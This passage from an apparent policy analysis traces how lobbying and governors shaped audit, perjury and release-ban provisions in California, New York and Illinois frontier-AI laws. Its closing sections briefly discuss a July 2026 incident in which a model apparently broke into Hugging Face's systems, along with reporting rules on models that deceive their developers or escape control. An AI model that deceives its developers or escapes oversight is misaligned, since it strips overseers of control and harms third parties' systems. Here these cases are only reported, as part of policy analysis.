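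Removing the commission weakened the system, but removing the presumption made it stricter for companies, because the presumption would have let developers gain a legal advantage by paying for a certificate. A trace of that advantage remains in the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which makes an audit that follows a recognized standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, so a jury can consider a good audit and still find the developer careless.

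Under the same text, no developer has to hire a designated organization or undergo an audit to release a model. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* and says it carries out a main recommendation of Newsom's expert panel.

AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Bauer-Kahan proposed the registry before SB 53 lost its audit requirement, which the committee she chaired had added in July 2025. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) shows that her bill was due for a hearing on July 1, two weeks before her committee amended SB 53. The registry became law, but the audit requirement did not.

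### What made these laws possible

The Illinois audit requirement added little to what companies already had to do. By May 2026 every large developer doing business in California had to publish a safety framework, so the main new cost was paying someone to check it, starting in 2028. SB 53's audits would have started later, in 2030, so the delay alone can't explain why Illinois succeeded.

The governor made a clearer difference. On the day the House voted, Pritzker promised to sign the bill, so opponents had little chance to use a veto threat to get the text rewritten, as they had in New York. His promise also made the unanimous vote easier, because legislators did not have to defend a bill he might reject. But the unanimous vote doesn't show who wanted the audit, and the amendments include no reason for delaying it.

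Market size also helped, because a company can hardly withdraw from California, New York and Illinois, which lawmakers estimate make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' laws "substantially harmonized" and a national standard in practice, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are partly right. The laws define a frontier model and a catastrophic risk in much the same way, but a company now has to deal with three regulators, two different standard reporting deadlines and an audit requirement in one state.

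The break-in at Hugging Face can't explain the Illinois law, which the legislature passed six weeks earlier. It may have helped in California, where the Senate gave SB 813 its final approval on August 30 by 37–0. McNerney cited fresh evidence of threats from AI agents when Newsom signed the bill. But it already had support. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, had proposed it, and a Senate committee had approved it 10–0 in April 2025, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The committee voted on the version with the liability presumption, so its vote is weaker evidence of support for the final one.

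The big developers had also become less hostile to outside checks, at least at the federal level. In June 2026 Anthropic called for mandatory independent tests, and OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law included third-party audits. Neither proposal shows that the company behind it supported SB 315. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of the blueprint, objects that the audits and other major requirements rely on methods that "do not yet exist".

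This objection is strongest against audits that judge whether a model is safe enough. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without deciding how much risk is acceptable. That makes the Illinois audit easier to carry out than the FRONTIER Act's licensed assessments, and probably made it easier to pass.

The first Illinois audits may have to start before any auditor holds a California designation. California has until January 1, 2028 to set up its designation process, and Illinois's audit duty begins that same day. Illinois doesn't require auditors to have the designation, but having it could help them prove the "demonstrated competence" that Illinois does require.

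Congress could also stop them before then. Illinois lets a company follow a federal law instead of the state's only if the federal law requires equivalent audits, but Congress could override that condition too. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on audits, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* describes it as taking precedence over new state laws. A court might have to decide whether a duty enacted in 2026 counts as new, though Trahan's office has named SB 315 as one of the laws she has in mind. Under the bill as introduced, large developers would still face yearly audits, but under federal rules.

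## Did lobbying cause the cuts, and did they make the bills worse?

Lobbying very probably caused legislators to cut SB 1047's perjury clause. It probably also contributed to the loss of SB 53's audits and of the RAISE Act's ban on unreasonably risky releases, but in each of those cases the governor's office joined the negotiations and has not fully explained its role. The perjury clause was the easiest of the three to give up. The case for cutting the audits was the weakest, because SB 53 had allowed four years for an audit industry to develop.

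### How to tell whether lobbying caused a cut

To say that lobbying caused a cut is to say that the clause would have survived if nobody had lobbied against it. Nobody can rerun the negotiation, so the case has to rest on four kinds of evidence:

- A dated request, in which someone asked for that change before legislators made it.
- Matching wording between the request and the new text.
- A legislator's own account of why the text changed.
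- The absence of another reason that would have been enough by itself.

A dated request shows what a company wanted, but legislators refuse many requests, including five of the fifteen that Anthropic made on SB 1047. Matching wording in a request and an amendment is stronger evidence when the words are unusual. In July 2024, Anthropic objected to "broad pre-harm enforcement" in SB 1047. In August, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, published on the bill's campaign site, explained that civil penalties had been narrowed to avoid "stakeholder concerns about premature enforcement". But when legislators only delete a clause, there is no new wording to compare.

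Legislators' accounts need care too. A sponsor may exaggerate an industry's influence to excuse a retreat, or play it down to look independent.

| Test | SB 1047: perjury clause | SB 53: audits | RAISE Act: release ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated request | Yes, three weeks before the cut | Industry objected when the committee added them; the most explicit requests concern other bills | Companies asked New York to follow SB 53, which has no ban |
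| Matching wording | None to compare | None to compare | New text copied from SB 53 |
| Legislator's account | Wiener credited Anthropic and others | Committee analysts cited "opposition concerns"; Wiener could not recall details | Gounardes described investors' pressure and the governor's insistence |
| Another sufficient reason | None that is convincing | Possibly the governor's wishes or the lack of auditors | Possibly vagueness, legal risk or uniformity |
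| Evidence that lobbying caused it | Strong | Moderate | Moderate |

### The perjury clause

Anthropic asked for the perjury clause to be removed on July 23, 2024, and the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill without it on August 15. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* quotes Wiener saying the amendments did not reflect "100% of the changes requested by Anthropic". THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) has a version of the sentence that refers to "all stakeholders" instead. In both versions, he presents the amendments as a response to requests.

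The other explanations are weak. Eight House Democrats wrote to Newsom opposing the bill, but Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* reports that they did so shortly before the committee's decision, probably too late to influence the amendments. Perjury is also an old offence and raises no unusual constitutional problem.

The clause had become a public embarrassment because opponents were telling founders they could go to jail for honest mistakes. Wiener may have cut it to end that argument rather than because he agreed with the critics. That would still count as an effect of lobbying, since the critics had made the claim to change the bill. It is harder to say which critics mattered most, because Anthropic offered support in return for amendments, while Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had made the clause notorious.

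### The audits in SB 53

The best evidence on why the audits were removed is the September 11, 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It lists changes made "to address opposition concerns", and the omission of the audits comes first. The committee had added the audits itself and had no obvious reason to misdescribe why they were gone. But its staff were describing other people's negotiations, and they did not say which opponent had asked for what.

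The bill's supporters still backed the audits before the Appropriations Committee amended SB 53. In August, Encode (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, published a coalition letter asking the committee to pass the bill and describing the audits as part of it. On August 21, the Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade association, wrote to the committee to oppose the bill. The committee amended it eight days later.

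Trade groups were also opposing audits in other California bills that month. In a letter published by TechNet (2025), a coalition asked for the audit requirement in AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, to be "fully deleted". The Consumer Technology Association complained to Newsom about audits in SB 503, a health care bill (CTA, 2025). The privacy committee had added those audits on the same day that it added audits to SB 53. These letters make it likely that the industry also wanted SB 53's audits removed, but neither letter contains a request to remove them.

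The date of the cut also helps show who was responsible. An article that Transformer corrected on September 5 places the cut in the previous week, which suggests it was made in the Appropriations Committee's amendments of August 29, not the larger rewrite of September 5. Wiener described the later floor amendments at a hearing on September 11. He listed the new revenue threshold, the lower penalty and the loss of the Attorney General's rulemaking power, but not the removal of the audits, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had added the audits in July, did not mention them either.

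At the same hearing, Adam Billen of Encode attributed the "final round of amendments" to negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. If the audits had been removed before that round, his account may not apply to them. The decision would then have come out of the suspense file, where the committee gives few reasons.

### The release ban in the RAISE Act

Governor Hochul directly caused this cut. According to City & State (2025), she at first treated her near copy of SB 53 as her best offer. People who had reviewed it told The American Prospect that it lacked the release ban. Senator Gounardes later told the San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach and that "we could not get them to see our point of view".

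Her reasons for insisting are less certain. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports that companies had been urging New York to follow SB 53 more closely. Gounardes said he felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations. He could describe that pressure firsthand, but he could only infer what had persuaded the governor.

Hochul was also raising money for her 2026 campaign. The Public Press, citing The New York Times, reports that she sought donations in San Francisco with the help of Ron Conway, a backer of Leading the Future, and Julie Samuels of the trade group Tech:NYC. Both organizations had lobbied against the bill. But Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, had co-hosted an event that raised nearly $250,000 for her. Both sides helped her raise money, so the fundraising doesn't show which side she listened to.

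The Public Press found that the provisions Hochul's text took from SB 53 matched California's wording by about 95%. This shows that the wording came from a statute, not from a company's letter. SB 53 had no release ban because Wiener left it out after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Hochul's text therefore brought a concession made in California into New York law.

### Other explanations for the cuts

Fear of a veto is the most common alternative explanation for the cuts. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, note that Hochul often used chapter amendments to sign bills she might otherwise have vetoed. But lobbyists can create that fear by persuading the governor, so it is a separate cause only if the governor would have objected anyway. Newsom's own expert group had stressed independent evaluation, which makes it less likely that he objected on principle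 to SB 53's audits.

State budgets explain little about the cuts. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 estimated that the Department of Justice would spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mainly to handle reports and enforce the law. Developers would have paid for the audits, which would not have begun until 2030. State costs could explain why legislators moved incident reports to another agency, but they are a poor explanation for dropping the audits.

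Constitutional doubts about interstate commerce are a more plausible explanation for the removal of the RAISE Act's ban. Expert criticism could explain the removal of the audits, because even their supporters admitted that AI auditing was a young field. Neither problem required legislators to remove the provisions entirely. They could have defined "unreasonable risk" more precisely or postponed the start date for audits.

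Some changes have no political cause. In April 2024 the California Senate Judiciary Committee explained in a footnote that the words "in 2024" had been left in SB 1047's definition of a covered model by mistake, and Wiener agreed to remove them. Someone who compared only the two versions might attribute the change to lobbying over which models the bill covered.

Sponsors may also ask for more than they expect to get, so they have something to concede. If so, lobbying gets credit for a cut the sponsor had planned. The three cases show little sign of this. Legislators widened SB 1047's perjury clause in April, and Wiener was still defending it in July. The audits in SB 53 came from Bauer-Kahan's committee, though this may have made them easier for Wiener to give up. Gounardes said he would keep trying to fix what he had conceded.

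### Lobbying before there is a bill

Comparing versions of a bill cannot detect influence that kept a clause out of the first draft. If a company persuades a legislator not to include a release ban, for example, a count of amendments will not show that lobbying, even though the company got what it wanted. The method therefore finds influence most easily where lobbyists failed to keep the clause out at the start.

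One partial remedy is to compare a first draft with the expert advice behind it. Newsom's group recommended that outsiders check developers' claims, but Wiener's draft of July 8, 2025 had no audits, and the Assembly committee added them a week later. The comparison doesn't show why the draft left out audits. Wiener may have expected opposition or thought that auditors were not ready. Calendars, emails and early drafts could settle such questions, but California law lets legislators withhold their correspondence.

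The same problem can hide the influence of safety groups. An advocate who persuades a senator to include incident reporting in the first draft has changed the bill as much as a lobbyist who later gets it removed, but only the removal is visible.

### What research on lobbying finds

The largest study of lobbying in Washington gives some reason to doubt that money decides most disputes. Frank Baumgartner, Beth Leech and three colleagues randomly chose 98 federal policy issues on which interest groups were active and followed them from 1999 to 2002. According to a Cato Institute review, they sorted the participants into 214 sides, each made up of people and organizations that wanted the same outcome. About 40% of the 2,221 advocates were government officials.

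For *Does Money Buy Power?* (2007), Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues conducted more than 300 interviews and recorded whether each participant got all, some or none of what it wanted. They then compared the results with lobbying budgets, campaign donations, staff, members and other resources. No resource had a correlation with success as high as 0.10, which would account for only 1% of the variation in outcomes. On issues where they could compare opposing sides, the side with more of a given resource won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on the resource.

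Their later book, *Lobbying and Policy Change*, found that 60% of campaigns failed to change policy. Defenders of existing law had a large advantage because legislators have little time and give more weight to the possible losses from a change than to the possible gains. In one case, telephone companies and nearly 100 allied groups tried to abolish a 3% tax on phone bills. They faced no organized opposition, and only two House members voted against their bill. But the Senate ran out of time, and by the next Congress the budget surplus that would have paid for the change was gone.

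Money and success are only weakly linked for two main reasons. Rich and poor groups often work on the same side, so the sides are more evenly matched than their members. Groups also spend more when their opponents do. If both parties to a lawsuit hire excellent lawyers, the better-paid lawyer may win only half the time, but a party with no lawyer would probably lose. Likewise, the study doesn't show that a company could stop lobbying without consequences.

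These findings apply better to whole bills than to single clauses. AI companies defend existing law when they oppose a federal bill, so the study would predict the failure of such bills in Congress even without heavy spending. If a company got an audit requirement cut from a bill that then passed, the study would count it as having got part of what it wanted, the same category as a company that won something trivial. The study also began with issues that lobbyists were already working on, so it could not count subjects that never reached Congress.

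Later research attributes more influence to money and organized business. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) compared 1,779 proposed policy changes with public opinion and concluded that wealthy people and business groups had substantial influence on the results, while average citizens had little. Other political scientists replied that the rich and the middle class usually want the same policies, which makes their influence hard to separate.

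In an experiment Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and told a randomly chosen subset that the attendees were donors. The offices that were told this made senior officials available three to four times as often. The experiment did not measure whether the meetings changed any law. Baumgartner's team has since returned to its original 98 issues. In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues ask whether business has gained an advantage, but the abstract does not give an answer.

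The RAISE Act fits part of this research. Leech and her colleagues also found that large memberships did not help groups win, whereas allies inside government sometimes did. The Public Press reports that 73 of the 79 letters legislators received supported the bill, and that polls put support among New Yorkers at 84%. Hochul, who had the deciding role, preferred California's text and still rewrote the bill.

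### Did the cuts make the bills worse?

SB 53 makes large developers follow their safety plans and punishes misleading statements about them, so critics go too far when they argue that the cuts removed the only duties with real force. But the developer decides what its plan requires. New York's release ban would have imposed a limit that the developer did not choose, and California's audits would have had an outsider check whether the developer kept its promises.

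The narrower reporting rules are harder to defend. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, called the bill's disclosure rules "evidence-generating policy" that could guide later laws. This is a good argument for starting with transparency, but it depends on companies reporting near misses to the state. Under SB 53, companies must report a stolen model only after someone has died or been injured. The San Francisco Public Press reports that New York's chapter amendment adopted the same condition, although Gounardes had written the original text to avoid it. New York kept its 72-hour deadline but applied it to fewer incidents.

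The opposing case is that the cuts removed rules that companies could not reliably follow. New York's ban did not specify how much risk was unreasonable. The TechNet letter on AB 1018 called the audit industry "virtually non-existent" and warned that audits would expose trade secrets and enrich a handful of firms. It also argued that developers were fully able to assess themselves. A shortage of auditors is a real problem for an audit requirement that takes effect immediately, but SB 53's would have started in 2030. The self-assessment argument assumes that developers will report honestly on themselves, which audits are meant to check.

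Changes that protected open models are easier to defend. Limiting SB 1047's shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled solved a specific practical problem and left the main duty in place. This does little to justify the cuts to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because those cuts mostly affected checks on the largest developers.

The perjury clause was a smaller loss, because prosecutors would rarely have been able to use it. Legislators could have replaced it with a fixed civil penalty for false statements, which would have reassured founders and still punished a company for lying, even if no one had been hurt yet.

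Supporters of the compromises also argue that they made passage possible. The Los Angeles Times reported in August 2024 that some people thought Wiener's amendments weakened SB 1047 but made it more likely to pass the Assembly. The bill passed, but Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law after their cuts, though this doesn't prove that each cut was necessary. Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047, gave SB 53 about a 75% chance of becoming law, but Transformer published his estimate after the bill had lost its audit requirement, so it doesn't show how much removing the requirement helped. Illinois later enacted an audit requirement with the governor's support, which suggests that SB 53's requirement might have survived if Newsom had wanted it.

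Uniformity between states has some value of its own. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, Morrison Foerster expects the rewrite to ease compliance for companies that operate in both states. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told IAPP that both laws should be "the starting point, not the finish line". Whether legislators go further depends partly on whether the laws produce evidence they can use.

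### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but most of its early results are kept out of public view. Incident reports, whistleblower reports and summaries of internal risk assessments are exempt from California's public records law. McGuireWoods (2025) notes that the Office of Emergency Services will start publishing anonymized incident totals in 2027. The Attorney General must also start reporting on whistleblowers then.

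Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and his office can investigate a company without announcing it, so the absence of a well-known case would not prove that every developer had complied. The Department of Justice expected to need eight staff for the July 2025 version of the bill, under which it would also have handled incident reports. Enforcement depends heavily on information from insiders, and whistleblowers who win a retaliation case can recover their lawyers' fees, according to the National Law Review.

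Published safety plans are easier to see, but most of the large developers had them before SB 53, so finding one on a company's website in 2026 doesn't show that the law put it there. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented the bill as turning voluntary commitments into law. The law should make a difference when a company wants to abandon a burdensome promise, because the company now has to publish the change and its reasons or risk a penalty. A useful study would compare each company's plans before and after January 2026 and check whether the promises became more specific.

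The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was an early test of the narrower reporting rules. Nobody reported an injury, so OpenAI's duty to tell California about it probably depended on the rule about models that deceive their developer. That rule excludes evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour, and OpenAI could have argued that it was running such an evaluation. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have been more likely to require a report.

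OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly anyway, but a company whose model escaped without reaching anyone else's systems would have less reason to do so. The totals due in 2027 will exclude incidents that developers did not have to report, so a low number could mean either that few models escaped control or that few escapes met the definition.

New York offers no comparison yet. The chapter amendment postponed the RAISE Act until January 2027, so no state has tested a release ban on frontier models.
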